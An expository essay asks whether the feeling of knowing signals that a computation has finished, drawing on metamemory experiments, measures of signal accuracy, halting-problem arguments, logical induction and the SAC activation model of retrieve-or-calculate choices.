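# The feeling of knowing: does felt certainty show that a computation has finished?

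## What the feeling of knowing is and what it would have to track

The feeling of knowing is the sense, before an answer has come, that one knows it or could retrieve it. Psychologists have measured it since the 1960s as part of the study of metamemory, which covers what people believe about their own memories and how well they judge them. Machines can have a functional feeling of knowing, which is a signal or report that they can answer a question. "Functional" means that the term does not imply that the machine experiences anything.

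Most people have felt sure they knew a name they couldn't recall. In *Memory's Knowledge of Its Own Knowledge*, Koriat (1994) describes spending a day at a conference trying to recall the author of a book on thinking. Koriat was sure of knowing the name, quite sure that it contained a W and an N, and a little less sure of an S. A friend suggested Wason, which fitted the letters but was wrong. Koriat later remembered the right name, McKellar, which contains none of those letters.

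Someone who looks at 23 × 27 can usually tell, before doing either, whether they will remember the product or have to work it out. A few people know that it is 621, but most see straight away that they will have to multiply.

Something reaches the person ahead of the answer in both cases, and it is not obvious what it indicates.

### Stored, finished, correct

The feeling might indicate that the answer is in the person's memory or that they have the means to work it out. It might indicate that the process producing the answer has finished, meaning it has reached the output it will return. Or it might indicate that this output is correct.

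These can occur separately. Koriat had "McKellar" in memory all day, but every attempt to retrieve it failed. A person who can multiply can work out 621 without having stored it. A process can also finish on the wrong answer. In *How Do We Know That We Know?*, Koriat (1993) imagines someone who answers "Liechtenstein" when asked for the tiny principality between France and Spain. The search has finished, but the correct answer is Andorra.

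An intermediate result is anything a process produces on the way to its output. The letters W and N were intermediate results, and so is 460 (23 × 20) for someone partway through the calculation. Recognising the question is also an intermediate result, and it comes very early.

Leaving correctness aside for a moment, the feeling can be present or absent and the computation finished or unfinished, which gives four combinations:

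- Feeling present, computation finished: a person who learned the times tables hears "7 × 8", feels certain, and has 56 ready before speaking.
- Feeling present, computation unfinished: Koriat at the conference, or a quiz contestant who hits the buzzer and then finds nothing to say.
- Feeling absent, computation finished: "Canberra" comes to mind when someone asks for the capital of Australia, but the person takes it for a stray association and reports having no idea.
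- Feeling absent, computation unfinished: someone looks at 23 × 27, has no sense of the answer, and has not yet started multiplying.

The feeling of knowing does not always mean that a computation has finished. If it were a reliable sign of completion, the feeling and completion would rarely occur without each other. But in the tip-of-the-tongue state, the best-known example in the literature, a person feels that a word is about to arrive and cannot produce it. The feeling may still make completion more likely, or some feelings of knowing (perhaps the very quick ones) may come from a finished process whose result the person has not yet put into words.

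"Finished" only makes sense when applied to a particular process. Koriat's memory search could have found "McKellar" early on, with the failure coming later, between finding the name and saying it. The search would then have finished, but not the process of saying the name. The anecdote doesn't rule this out, although the letters that came to mind all belonged to "Wason", which makes it less likely.

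### Before, during and after

Timing also distinguishes the feeling of knowing from confidence. Someone asked to multiply 23 by 27 can judge before starting whether the product will come from memory. Halfway through the multiplication, they may sense that they are close to the answer. Once they have written 621, they can still judge whether it is right. That judgement is confidence, an agent's estimate of how likely an answer it has already produced is to be correct. Koriat (1997) likewise places feeling-of-knowing judgements before or during the attempt to retrieve an answer and applies confidence to the answer retrieved.

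Psychologists have used "feeling of knowing" for two different judgements. In some experiments, people see a question and must say very quickly, before retrieving anything, whether they know the answer. In others, they first try and fail to recall the answer, then say whether they would recognise it. In their handbook chapter *Metamemory*, Dunlosky and Thiede (2013) use the term only for the second judgement, defining it as the likelihood of recognising an answer that one currently cannot recall.

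Quick judgements cover every question, including those whose answer the person will recall half a second later. Judgements after failed recall cover only questions the person has already failed to answer correctly, so none of them follows a process that has just finished with the right answer. Even if accurate, these later judgements cannot show that the feeling signals successful completion, because the experimenter has excluded every case of it.

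### Hart's experiment and the idea of a monitor

The judgement after failed recall has the longer experimental history. Joseph Hart, according to Dunlosky and Thiede, checked whether introspective reports were accurate, whereas some psychologists in the early twentieth century had treated them as direct observations of the mind. In the method from Hart's *Memory and the feeling-of-knowing experience* (1965), participants try to answer general-knowledge questions, such as which planet is the largest in the solar system. For each question they miss, they predict whether they would recognise the answer. They then take a multiple-choice test on it (Pluto, Venus, Earth or Jupiter?), and the experimenter compares their predictions with the results.

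Hart ran two experiments, with 22 and 16 participants, and concluded that the feeling is a "relatively accurate" indicator of what memory holds. People gave higher judgements to answers they later recognised than to answers they later missed.

Schacter (1983), in *Feeling of Knowing in Episodic Memory*, measured how well the feeling of knowing predicts recognition. Sixteen Toronto students studied 72 pairs of words. Given the first word of a pair, they tried to recall the second, said whether they would recognise it, and then tried to pick it out from six options. They were tested on half the pairs about 20 minutes after studying and on the other half a week later. Among the words they had failed to recall, on the first day they recognised 66% of those they had said they would recognise and 52% of those they had said they would not. A week later the figures were 44% and 32%. Random guessing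 would get 17%. Schacter calls the effect in almost all earlier studies "rather modest", which seems fair.

Some apparent errors in feeling-of-knowing judgments come from the recognition test used to check them. Nelson, Gerler and Narens (1984), in *Accuracy of Feeling-of-Knowing Judgments for Predicting Perceptual Identification and Relearning*, point out that a participant can pick the right option by luck, or by eliminating the others, without knowing the answer. A participant who correctly reported not knowing it then appears to have been wrong.

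The wording of the question also affects how accurate the judgements are. Hart's definition of the feeling did not distinguish "I know it" from "I could identify it later". Widner and Smith (1996), in *Feeling-of-Knowing Judgments from the Subject's Perspective*, found that judgements were substantially more accurate when participants focused on the prediction than when they assessed what they believed they knew.

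Koriat's more basic objection is that the experimenter, not the participant, decides what counts as a failure. In the usual procedure, a participant who correctly answers "Andorra" moves on to the next question, while one who wrongly answers "Liechtenstein" has to give a feeling-of-knowing judgement, even though both have finished searching and have an answer. The procedure therefore groups people who gave a wrong answer with people who gave none, and asking for the judgement tells the first group that they were wrong. Schacter avoided giving that hint by collecting judgements on every item, recalled or not. The grouping mattered little in that study anyway, because only about 10% to 15% of the failures were wrong answers rather than blanks.

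Hart also proposed an explanation for the accuracy. On this view, now known as trace access, the feeling of knowing comes from directly detecting the stored answer. Memory contains a monitor that can register whether an item is there without retrieving it, and in Hart's words the feeling "can serve as an indicator of what is stored in memory". Such a monitor would help people avoid searching for answers they don't have, keep searching for ones they do, and avoid relearning what they already know.

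Koriat, who rejects the trace-access view, explains it by comparison with a computer's file directory, which lists the names of the files on a disk. A program looking for a file checks the directory first. If the name is missing, the program reports "File not found" without opening anything. It fetches the file only if the name is listed. Checking and fetching are separate operations, so the check can succeed while the fetch fails. On the trace-access view, this happens when a word is on the tip of the tongue.

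Even if trace access, the hypothesis most favourable to the feeling of knowing, were true, the feeling would show only that memory holds an entry for the answer. It would not show that retrieval had finished, because the check comes before retrieval. Nor would it show that the entry was correct, just as a directory lists a file whether or not its contents are accurate. And someone who has never memorised 23 × 27 has no entry to find, even though they could work out the answer in a minute.

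It has three main rivals. According to the cue-familiarity hypothesis, the feeling reflects how familiar the terms of the question are. According to the accessibility hypothesis, it reflects how much information comes to mind, right or wrong. On that account, Koriat's certainty about McKellar would have come from the letters of "Wason". According to the early-read hypothesis, a fast feeling of knowing comes from a first glimpse of the answer itself.

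Hart's result doesn't show which of these explanations is right. Anything that tends to go along with having the answer would make the feeling somewhat accurate, though researchers have often taken its accuracy as evidence for a monitor. Schacter gives the example of a person with no interest in baseball who is asked whether they would recognise the name of the New York Yankees' second baseman in 1962. They can correctly say no without searching their memory for the name.

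### Measuring how good a signal is

A signal of knowing can be good in two ways, and the difference matters for people and machines alike. It can rank cases well, with higher values for the questions that turn out successes. It can also be well calibrated, which means that the stated probabilities agree with how often success occurs. Here is an invented example, in which a person gives the chance of recognising the answer to each of 30 questions and then takes the test:

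| Stated chance | Questions | Successes | Actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 | 6 | 60% |
| 70% | 10 | 3 | 30% |
| 50% | 10 | 1 | 10% |

Pairing each of the 10 successes with each of the 20 failures gives 200 pairs. The success had the higher stated chance in 123 pairs and the lower in 23, and the two were tied in 54.

Gamma is a rank correlation that runs from −1 to 1 and ignores ties. Here it is (123 − 23) / (123 + 23), or about 0.68. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen success has a higher score than a randomly chosen failure, with a tie counting as half. Here it is (123 + 27) / 200 = 0.75. Guessing would give 0.5.

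D-prime measures how well a "yes" in a yes/no judgement separates successes from failures, apart from any general bias towards saying yes. If only the 90% answers count as "yes", 60% of the successes and 20% of the failures get a yes. Converting each proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve and subtracting gives 0.25 − (−0.84), or about 1.1. If the 70% answers count as "yes" too, the number of yeses doubles from 10 to 20, but d-prime only rises to about 1.2.

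By all three measures, this person separates successes from failures fairly well, but they are also badly overconfident, with an average stated chance of 70% against a success rate of 33%. If they said 60%, 30% and 10% instead of 90%, 70% and 50%, their calibration would be perfect, but gamma, AUROC and d-prime would not change because the order of the questions would stay the same. Conversely, someone who said "33%" to every question would be calibrated on average but have no idea which questions they could answer.

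All of these measures compare a signal with an outcome, which in this literature is nearly always later recognition or recall. Testing whether a signal tracks completion would require comparing it with whether the process had finished when the signal occurred, which requires an independent record of when the process stopped.

Feeling-of-knowing researchers mostly report gamma. Nelson (1984), in *A comparison of current measures of the accuracy of feeling-of-knowing predictions*, reviewed eight measures, including a difference score of Hart's, and favoured gamma. Vuorre and Metcalfe note that this was partly because gamma should not depend on how well people do at the task. With 32 students and general-knowledge questions, Nelson, Gerler and Narens found an average gamma of 0.29 between the feeling of knowing and recognition. This means that, of 100 untied pairs of a recognised and an unrecognised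 answer, the feeling was stronger for the recognised one in about 65, compared with 50 expected by chance. The same formula gives about 0.28 for Schacter's percentages on the first day and 0.25 after a week.

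## Formal theory: can a process tell whether it has finished?

Logicians have traditionally said that an agent knows a fact if it holds in every situation compatible with the agent's information, whether or not the agent can work it out. By this definition, everyone knows that 23 × 27 = 621, and every other theorem of arithmetic, because no situation makes them false. Someone who intercepts an encrypted message may also "know" what it says without having the key. *Algorithmic Knowledge* (Halpern, Moses and Vardi, 1994) calls this implicit knowledge and adds a second kind for agents that have to act on what they know.

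In their account, each agent has a procedure that takes a statement and the agent's data and returns "yes", "no" or "?". The agent has algorithmic knowledge of the statement if the procedure returns "yes". A "no" means that the agent doesn't know the statement to be true, not that the statement is false. A "?" means that the procedure failed to determine whether the agent knows it. For the statement "23 × 27 = 621", the procedure returns "yes" straight away for someone who has memorised the product. For most people it returns "?" until they have done the multiplication.

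So far, the procedure can wrongly return "yes", and Halpern and colleagues accept that algorithmic knowledge is a kind of belief unless the procedure is sound. *Probabilistic Algorithmic Knowledge* calls a procedure sound if "its definite answers are correct", meaning that it returns "yes" only when the agent implicitly knows the statement and "no" only when the agent doesn't. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a procedure that always returns "?" never gives a wrong answer. A complete procedure never returns "?". The person who confidently answered "Liechtenstein" had an unsound procedure, and a more cautious procedure would have returned "?".

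Halpern and colleagues also require every procedure to stop within one round, their basic unit of activity. A longer calculation has to run over several rounds, with the procedure returning "?" ("I don't know") in the meantime. So a "?" alone doesn't show whether the search has ended without an answer or is still going on.

### The completion flag

An agent always implicitly knows whether it has algorithmic knowledge of something, according to a short proof by Halpern and colleagues. The procedure and the data it works on are both part of the agent's own state, so nothing outside the agent can affect the result. But "implicitly" means only that the agent's state settles the matter. Some part of the agent still has to read it off. (Whether people who know something always know that they know it is an older dispute in philosophy.)

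A programmer can make a process signal that it has finished by using a single bit, called a completion flag. The process sets the flag to 0 when it starts and to 1 in its last instruction, after it has written its output. Any other part of the system can then check whether the process has finished by reading one bit, even if the process took a week.

Detecting completion is therefore easy if the report depends on the flag. But a report could instead depend on whether the output location contains anything, and halfway through 23 × 27 it might contain the partial result 460. The report could also depend on a flag still set from the previous question, or on something that usually accompanies finishing, such as how familiar the question is. All of these reports would agree with the flag much of the time, so an experimenter could only tell them apart by finding cases where they disagree, for instance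 by interrupting the process.

A flag at 1 doesn't mean the output is correct, and a flag at 0 shows only that the process has not finished yet, not whether it ever will.

### Predicting the output

The feeling of knowing comes before the answer. If the process has already finished outside awareness, the feeling could come from something like a flag that marks it as finished. Otherwise the feeling has to be a prediction, which is much harder to make.

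The standard proof of this goes back to Alan Turing. In a letter to *The Computer Journal* headed "An impossible program", Strachey (1965) recalls that Turing explained it in a railway carriage in 1953, and that Strachey promptly forgot the details. The proof turned out to be only a few lines long:

1. Suppose that there is a function T that examines any program and returns "true" if the program will eventually stop and "false" if it will run forever.
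2. Write a program P that begins by applying T to P itself.
3. If T returns "true", P goes back to its first line and does the same again, forever. If T returns "false", P stops.
4. P therefore runs forever if T predicts that it will stop, and stops if T predicts that it will run forever. T is wrong about P either way, so no such function can exist.

This is a diagonal argument, and it applies to what a process outputs as well as to whether it stops. *A Turing test for free will* (Lloyd, 2013) applies it to "deciders", meaning any system that takes in a problem and returns yes or no by following rules. No general method can predict, for every decider and every problem, whether the decider will reach a decision and what it will be. This limit also applies to a decider's predictions about itself.

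One might object that real deciders don't have unlimited time. Suppose, then, that each one has a time limit, and that no answer by the deadline counts as a no. Anyone can now find out the decision by running the decider until the deadline. What Lloyd asks is whether there is a quicker way that always works. Here is a small invented example with three deciders and three questions:

| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
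|---|---|---|---|
| Decider 1 | **yes** | no | no |
| Decider 2 | yes | **no** | yes |
| Decider 3 | no | no | **yes** |

The answers on the diagonal are yes, no, yes. Reversing them gives no, yes, no, which differs from Decider 1 on Question 1, from Decider 2 on Question 2 and from Decider 3 on Question 3. The full table has a row for every decider that works within the time limit. Suppose some method could fill in any cell within that limit. Then one could build a decider that uses the method to find the diagonal cell for each question and gives the opposite answer. This decider would also work within the limit, so it would have a row in the table. But it would differ from every row, including its own, which is impossible. So any method that fills in every cell correctly must sometimes take longer than the limit. The argument adapts a theorem by Hartmanis and Stearns, who also showed that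 computing the reversed diagonal takes at most on the order of T² steps for a time limit of T, so the predictions are possible, but some come too late to be useful.

Lloyd concludes that "It is less efficient to simulate yourself than it is simply to be yourself." This goes further than the proof, which shows that some decisions have no short cut, but not that any particular decision lacks one. Lloyd's own habit at a restaurant in Santa Fe is a good counterexample. Lloyd would study the menu for a long time, feeling that anything was possible, but always ordered the same half plate of chile rellenos, and Lloyd's wife knew the order in advance.

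The diagonal argument rules out a perfect general predictor, but a predictor can still be very good on ordinary cases. It can also return "I don't know" for the hard ones, as Halpern and colleagues' procedures do.

How good a predictor can be depends on how one counts the cases. Hamkins and Miasnikov (2013), in *The halting problem is decidable on a set of asymptotic probability one*, study Turing machines, simple idealised computers that read and write symbols on a tape. In one common version, where the tape has a left-hand end, a quick method can settle whether a program halts for a proportion of programs that approaches 100% as programs get larger. This works only because almost all of these programs soon run off the end of the tape. The proof fails for tapes that are endless in both directions. Even there, about 13.5% of large programs contain no instruction that leads to the halt state,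 so they obviously never halt.

Bienvenu, Desfontaines and Shen (2015), in *Generic algorithms for halting problem and optimal machines revisited*, get a less favorable result for programming languages in which the shortest program for any output is at most a fixed number of bits longer than in any other language. For each method of predicting whether programs halt, the share of programs it gets wrong or leaves unanswered stays above some positive level once programs are long enough. However, for any target error rate above zero, some method meets it at infinitely many program lengths.

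If a program has run for a long time without stopping, that is also evidence that it never will. In *Most Programs Stop Quickly or Never Halt*, Calude and Stay assume a computable probability distribution over running times and show how to calculate a cut-off after which a program still running has less than, for example, a one in a thousand chance of ever stopping. They also show that long running times are rare, but "long" means more than about a constant times 2^N steps for a program of N bits. For a 100-bit program, 2^N is already about 10^30.

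Software engineers have built tools that check whether many of the programs people write will terminate. *LLMs versus the Halting Problem* (2026) tests language models on the same job, using tasks from a competition for such tools.

We can infer little from the theorems about how well people can predict their own recall, because questions about planets or principalities are nothing like Strachey's program, which does the opposite of whatever T predicts. In people, predicting success probably makes it more likely, since someone who feels sure of knowing a name will search for longer and so is more likely to find it. A useful prediction also doesn't have to simulate the search. In the activation model of fast judgements, the prediction depends only on how active the question already is in memory.

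### What unfinished work can justify

Some intermediate results justify a great deal of confidence. Take the square root of 2. It lies between 1 and 2, because 1² is less than 2 and 2² is more. Bisection tries the midpoint, 1.5. Its square is 2.25, which is too big, so the root must lie between 1 and 1.5. The method then tries the midpoint of that interval, and so on:

| Step | Number tried | Its square | Root lies between | Largest possible error of the new midpoint |
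|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 2.25 | 1 and 1.5 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 1.25 | 1.5625 | 1.25 and 1.5 | 0.125 |
| 3 | 1.375 | 1.8906 | 1.375 and 1.5 | 0.0625 |
| 4 | 1.4375 | 2.0664 | 1.375 and 1.4375 | 0.03125 |
| 5 | 1.40625 | 1.9775 | 1.40625 and 1.4375 | 0.015625 |

After five steps, we can be certain that the root begins with 1.4, although the calculation is still going on. It would never finish if the goal were the exact root, because every number that bisection tries is a fraction and no fraction equals the square root of 2.

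As long as the arithmetic is correct, the root is certain to stay inside the interval, because every step keeps the square of the lower end below 2 and the square of the upper end above 2. Each step halves the interval, so after n steps its width is 1/2^n. We therefore know before starting that 20 steps will narrow the root down to an interval less than a millionth wide. The diagonal argument allows us to predict exactly when this process will finish, because it concerns only methods that work for every program.

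Suppose someone looks for the square root of 2 by trying numbers until one has a square that begins with a 2. If they start with 1.5, they stop at once, because its square is 2.25. Their search has finished and its flag would read 1, but the answer is off by nearly 0.09 and nothing in the search reveals this. "Liechtenstein" is the same sort of answer, because it fits "tiny principality" but the search stopped before checking "between France and Spain".

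So an unfinished computation can justify confidence, but only if its intermediate result limits how wrong the answer could be. Koriat's W and N set no such limit, because they came from the wrong name. A computation can also finish without justifying any confidence.

Bisection is an anytime algorithm, meaning that one can stop it at any point and use its best answer so far, which improves the longer it runs. Its performance profile describes how good the answer is after a given amount of time. This profile is guaranteed for bisection, but for most anytime algorithms it is an average over past runs. Suppose a delivery company's route planner has usually found 80% of the possible savings after one second, 90% after two, 95% after three and 97% after four. If each second of waiting costs the company as much as 4 percentage points of savings, the planner should stop after three seconds, because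 the fourth would gain only 2.

An average profile can justify saying "this route is probably close to the best" before the planner has found the best route, or even if it never does. But the justification holds only if the new problem is like the old ones. If the company starts delivering to islands with two ferries a day, three seconds of planning may produce a bad route, but the planner's estimate of its own performance will be just as high as before. A feeling of knowing that came from experience with similar questions would have the same weakness.

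### Probabilities for one's own beliefs

Bisection gives certainty about a range, and a performance profile gives an average for one kind of task. In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) look for a more general method, one that assigns sensible probabilities to any mathematical statement before anyone has proved or refuted it. Their examples include statements about the outputs of long computations and about the reasoner's own probabilities.

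Garrabrant and colleagues treat each probability as a price. A share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, so a probability of 70% is a price of 70 cents. Each day the reasoner sets new prices, while a slow process proves theorems one at a time. A reasoner is a logical inductor if no trader with an efficiently computable strategy can make unlimited profits at the reasoner's prices while risking only a limited amount. They prove that a computer program can meet this condition, and they derive their other results from the condition.

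If every program on a list eventually stops, and writing out the nth program is quick, then the probability that a logical inductor gives on day n to "the nth program stops" approaches 100% as n grows, however long the programs take to run. A reasoner that gave 100% to every program would do this too, but a logical inductor's probabilities also approach 0% on similar lists of programs that provably never stop. It can become justifiably confident about computations that nobody has finished because it has learned a pattern.

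If the reasoner gives a statement a probability of 73% on day n, it should also give a high probability that day to "my probability for this statement is between 70% and 80%". Garrabrant and colleagues prove that in the long run it does. If the reasoner's probability for the nth statement in an efficiently computable sequence lies inside a range by some small margin, the probability it gives to the claim "my probability is in this range" approaches 100%. If its probability for the statement lies outside the range by that margin, the probability it gives to the claim approaches 0%. The margin can shrink towards zero as the days pass. This works because the traders can respond to the current day's prices, so if the reasoner kept being wrong about its own prices, a trader could keep profiting.

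The margin matters for statements that refer to their own probability. Consider the statement "on day n, the reasoner will give this statement a probability below 80%". If the reasoner gives it 60%, the statement is true and 60% was too low, but if the reasoner gives it 95%, the statement is false and 95% was too high. As with Strachey's trick, a reasoner that had to answer true or false would be wrong either way. A logical inductor's probability for the statement approaches 80%, so closely that no efficient trader can tell which side of 80% it will fall on. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to a friend with a precise brain scanner asking how likely you think it is that, at 10am tomorrow, you will give this very claim a probability below 80%.

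They also show that a logical inductor trusts its future self. Its probability for a statement today approaches the average of the probabilities it expects to give later. And if it considers only the cases where it will later give the statement more than 95%, its probability today is at least about 95%. (The exact theorem softens the cut-off, because otherwise self-referring statements would break it.)

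A reasoner can expect to know something later that it doesn't know yet. For example, it can give each of the ten possible values of a distant digit of π a probability of 10% and still be nearly certain that it will know the digit once the computation has run. It expects its probability for the value 7 to have a 10% chance of ending up near 100% and a 90% chance of ending up near 0%, which averages out at its current 10%. Similarly, most people are confident that they can work out 23 × 27 but have little idea what the answer is before they do.

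All of this holds only in the long run. Garrabrant and colleagues say it's hard to say whether a logical inductor will be right about its own probability for a particular statement on a particular day, because it may not have learned the pattern yet. They also prove that no computable rule can give, for every provable statement, a day after which its probability will stay above, say, 99%. If there were such a rule for every level of probability short of 100%, a program could use it to decide whether any statement has a proof. The program would search for a proof while also checking whether the probability was ever below one of those levels after the day the rule gave for that level. If a statement has no proof, its probability doesn't approach 100%, so one of the two searches would always succeed. But no program can decide in general which statements have proofs.

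Logical induction shows that accurate beliefs about one's own beliefs are possible in principle, even when those beliefs refer to themselves, but it gives no reason to trust a particular feeling of certainty at a given moment. The algorithm is also far too slow to use, and it includes no method for choosing which questions to work on or when to stop.

### A question that stays open

A sense that something remains unanswered can be misleading too. Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *How An Algorithm Feels From Inside* (2008) describes a factory that sorts objects into "bleggs", which are furry blue eggs that glow in the dark and contain vanadium, and "rubes", which are red cubes containing palladium. About 2% of the blue eggs turn out to contain palladium. Suppose a worker has checked one of these eggs for colour, shape, texture, glow and contents. The worker can predict everything that matters about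 it and knows which bin it should go in, but it is still natural to ask whether it is *really* a blegg.

Yudkowsky explains this with two small neural networks. One has a unit for each observable property and connects every unit to every other. Once the worker has observed all the properties, every unit has a fixed value. The other network connects each property only to a central unit that stands for "blegg or rube". For 100 properties, this takes 100 connections instead of 4,950, and Yudkowsky considers it a better rough model of the brain. But the activation of the central unit can still vary after the worker has observed every property. Yudkowsky suggests that a mind built like this feels as if there is a question left to answer. For example, people who agree on Pluto's orbit, shape and mass can still argue about whether it is a planet.

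This is a thought experiment, and Yudkowsky offers no measurements of brains or of people's feelings. It also leaves out a step. Once all its inputs are fixed, a central unit in an ordinary network would normally settle on some value. A typical blegg would push that value close to one extreme, which may be why nobody wonders whether it is really a blegg. With the palladium egg, the unit might settle on a middling value, and the feeling of an open question would then need a further mechanism that treats such a value as unfinished. That mechanism would keep signalling "not finished" after the network had stopped changing, even with no more facts about the egg left to find.

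## Experiments on choosing quickly between remembering and calculating

People tend to know the answers to questions they have seen often, so a feeling of knowing based on the answer would usually agree with one based only on the question's familiarity. To tell the two apart, an experimenter needs questions that people have seen often but cannot answer from memory. Two-digit multiplication problems work well. Hardly anyone has memorised 23 × 27, so the experimenter can control how often each person sees the problem and how often they see its answer.

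In *What Determines Initial Feeling of Knowing?*, Reder and Ritter (1992) trained people on problems of this kind. Before answering each problem, people quickly judged whether they could retrieve the answer from memory or would have to compute it.

### Retrieve or calculate

People had 850 milliseconds after a problem appeared to choose "retrieve" or "calculate". If they chose "retrieve", they had 1.4 seconds to begin their answer, which is not enough time to work out 23 × 27. If they chose "calculate", they had 20 seconds. The first deadline was meant to stop people from retrieving the answer before they chose. Schunn, Reder and colleagues, who later extended the experiment, describe it in *To Calculate or Not to Calculate* (1997).

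A correct retrieval on time earned 50 points, and a correct calculation earned 5. Schunn and colleagues thought that without a strong incentive people would always calculate, to be safe.

People mostly chose correctly. *Strategy Selection in Mental Arithmetic Problem Solving* (Mckenzie-Kerr, 2007) tabulates the timings from Reder and Ritter's second experiment. For multiplication, people took about two-thirds of a second to choose. They then took an average of 1.3 seconds to answer when they had chosen "retrieve" and 9.1 seconds when they had chosen "calculate".

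People may choose a strategy before answering even when no one asks them to, so the experiment may not be forcing a judgement they would otherwise skip. As evidence, Schunn and colleagues cite an earlier study by Reder, in which the time people took just to answer a question equalled the time they took to choose a strategy plus the time they then took to answer.

In the first experiment, the pay scheme led many people to choose "retrieve" for every addition problem and try to add the numbers before time ran out. Reder and Ritter therefore replaced addition in the second experiment with an invented operation called "sharp", written #. To work out 23 # 27, you add the tens digits (2 + 2 = 4), add the units digits (3 + 7 = 10), multiply the two sums together and then by 3 (4 × 10 × 3 = 120), and give the last two digits, 20.

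In the second experiment, people practised 18 problems over 200 trials. Reder and Ritter mixed in problems that had the same two numbers but the other operator, so someone who had often seen 23 × 27 might now see 23 # 27. People had never seen the answer to the switched problem, yet they chose "retrieve" for switched problems as often as for the originals. How often they had seen the two numbers together predicted their choices.

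Reder and Ritter concluded that people's quick judgements were "not just based on an early read of the answer". Their result doesn't rule out that an early read contributes to these judgements.

### The early-read objection

It also doesn't rule out the possibility that people partly retrieve the answer to a different problem. Someone who sees 23 # 27 might mistake it for 23 × 27 and begin to retrieve 621. Their feeling of knowing would then come from a real answer, and the early-read hypothesis could still be true.

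Schunn and colleagues tested this by showing people some problems often but rarely letting them answer. They analysed data from 20 people, who each did 252 trials with 16 problems, each shown 7, 14 or 28 times. For 12 of the problems, people had to answer every time. For the other four, the screen went blank on five showings out of seven, as soon as the person had chosen "retrieve" or "calculate". These showings made the problem more familiar without letting anyone produce or study its answer. If the feeling came from an early read of some answer, right or wrong, these showings should not have made people choose "retrieve" more often.

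Overall, people chose well. Gamma between choosing "retrieve" and being able to answer correctly within 1.4 seconds was .82 for multiplication and .87 for sharp, and d-prime was 1.95 and 2.07 respectively. These gammas are far above the 0.29 for judgements after failed recall, but the quick choices also include problems that people go on to answer correctly. Despite these scores, about a third of the answers people gave after choosing "retrieve" were wrong.

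The main comparison used total exposure, the number of seconds a person had spent choosing, answering and studying each problem. People chose "retrieve" more often for problems with more exposure (F = 459.3, where chance would produce a value around 1). At equal exposure, whether they usually had to answer the problem made no difference (F below 1).

This comparison is weaker than it looks. Choosing took about 0.65 seconds, and calculating took about 7.5 seconds. Over seven showings of a rarely answered problem, someone who calculated both times would spend about 4.5 seconds choosing and 15 seconds calculating, plus the time spent studying the answer. Most of the exposure came from the two showings with an answer. If two problems had the same total exposure, people had probably answered them about equally often, so the early-read hypothesis would also predict little difference between them.

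A second analysis, of only the rarely answered problems, is more convincing. With study time and the number of attempted answers held constant, each extra showing went with about 14% higher odds of choosing "retrieve". Each extra attempt at an answer went with lower odds, the opposite of what an early read would produce. The extra showings did not make answers come any faster, so they apparently did not strengthen people's memory of the answer.

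Schunn and colleagues conclude that people could not have been basing their choices on an early read of any answer.

The safer conclusion is that an early read cannot be the whole explanation. In the analysis of all 16 problems, attempted answers also predicted "retrieve" choices, and each attempt was a stronger predictor than each showing of the problem. Schunn and colleagues attribute this to people spending longer on problems they had to answer, but an early read would produce the same result.

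In a second experiment, Schunn and colleagues again tested problems with switched operators and added a one-day delay. Within a single day, people again chose "retrieve" as often for switched problems as for the originals, although they could answer only about 3% of the switched problems in time, compared with 36% of the originals. After 24 hours the effect was much weaker. People were slightly more likely to choose "retrieve" for switched versions of problems they had practised more the day before, but the difference was not statistically significant. It came close to significance when the researchers excluded seven people who had chosen "retrieve" very rarely or very freely.

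### How the activation model works

Schunn and colleagues explain these results with a model called SAC, for "source of activation confusion". It represents memory as a network of nodes, with one for each number, operator, whole problem and answer. The node for the problem 23 × 27 has links from 23, × and 27, and a link to 621. Each node has a level of activation, and five equations determine how this changes and what the person chooses.

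1. **Resting level:** B = c × Σ tᵢ^(−d). Each past showing of a problem adds something to its node's resting level B, and the addition shrinks with the number of trials t since that showing. With the model's values (c = 5, d = 0.175), one showing adds 5 units after one trial, 3.3 after ten and 2.2 after a hundred. After 4,800 trials, which the model treats as a day, it adds only 1.1.
2. **Return to rest:** ΔA = −p × (A − B), with p = 0.8. After each trial, a node loses 80% of the difference between its current activation A and its resting level. A node at 60 with a resting level of 20 drops to 28, so activation from earlier trials soon stops mattering.
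3. **Link strength:** S = Σ tᵢ^(−0.12). A link gets stronger each time its two nodes occur together, and weakens slowly in between.
4. **Spread:** ΔA = Σ (Aₛ × S / ΣS). When a problem appears, each of its parts starts with 50 units of activation (Aₛ) and divides them among all its links in proportion to their strength. A problem's node adds up what it receives from the parts.
5. **Choice:** P = N[(A − T) / σ]. P is the probability of choosing "retrieve", A is the activation of the most active problem node, and T is the person's threshold. N is the proportion of a normal curve that lies below the value in brackets, and σ, the spread of the curve, is 45.

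Suppose that 23 and 27 have appeared in only one problem, 23 × 27, and that × has appeared in ten equally practised problems. Suppose also that each of the ten has a resting level of 40, roughly what the first equation gives for 17 showings spaced ten trials apart, and that the person's threshold is 100.

When 23 × 27 appears, its node receives all 50 units from 23 and all 50 from 27, but only 5 from ×, which has to divide its 50 among ten problems. With the resting level, this comes to 145. That is 45 above the threshold, or exactly one unit of spread, and 84% of a normal curve lies below that point. The chance of choosing "retrieve" is therefore about 84%. The same calculation for three problems that the person has never seen gives:

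| Problem shown | From the numbers | From the operator | Resting level | Total | Chance of "retrieve" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 × 27 (practised) | 100 | 5 | 40 | 145 | 84% |
| 23 # 27 (operator switched) | 100 | 0 | 40 | 140 | 81% |
| 23 × 18 (one new number) | 50 | 5 | 40 | 95 | 46% |
| 34 × 18 (two new numbers) | 0 | 5 | 40 | 45 | 11% |

The switched problem has no node of its own, so the choice depends on the most active node, the one for 23 × 27. That node loses only the 5 units it would have received from ×. An operator belongs to so many problems that it contributes almost nothing to any one of them, so changing it hardly affects the feeling of knowing, even though it changes the answer.

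This calculation does not use the answer, 621. The choice depends only on the problem's node, which activation reaches before it spreads to the answer's node. This also explains why a person would use a feeling of knowing when they could simply try to retrieve the answer. Recognising the problem is already a step towards retrieving the answer, so the feeling takes no extra work. In the terms used earlier, the feeling comes from a very early intermediate result.

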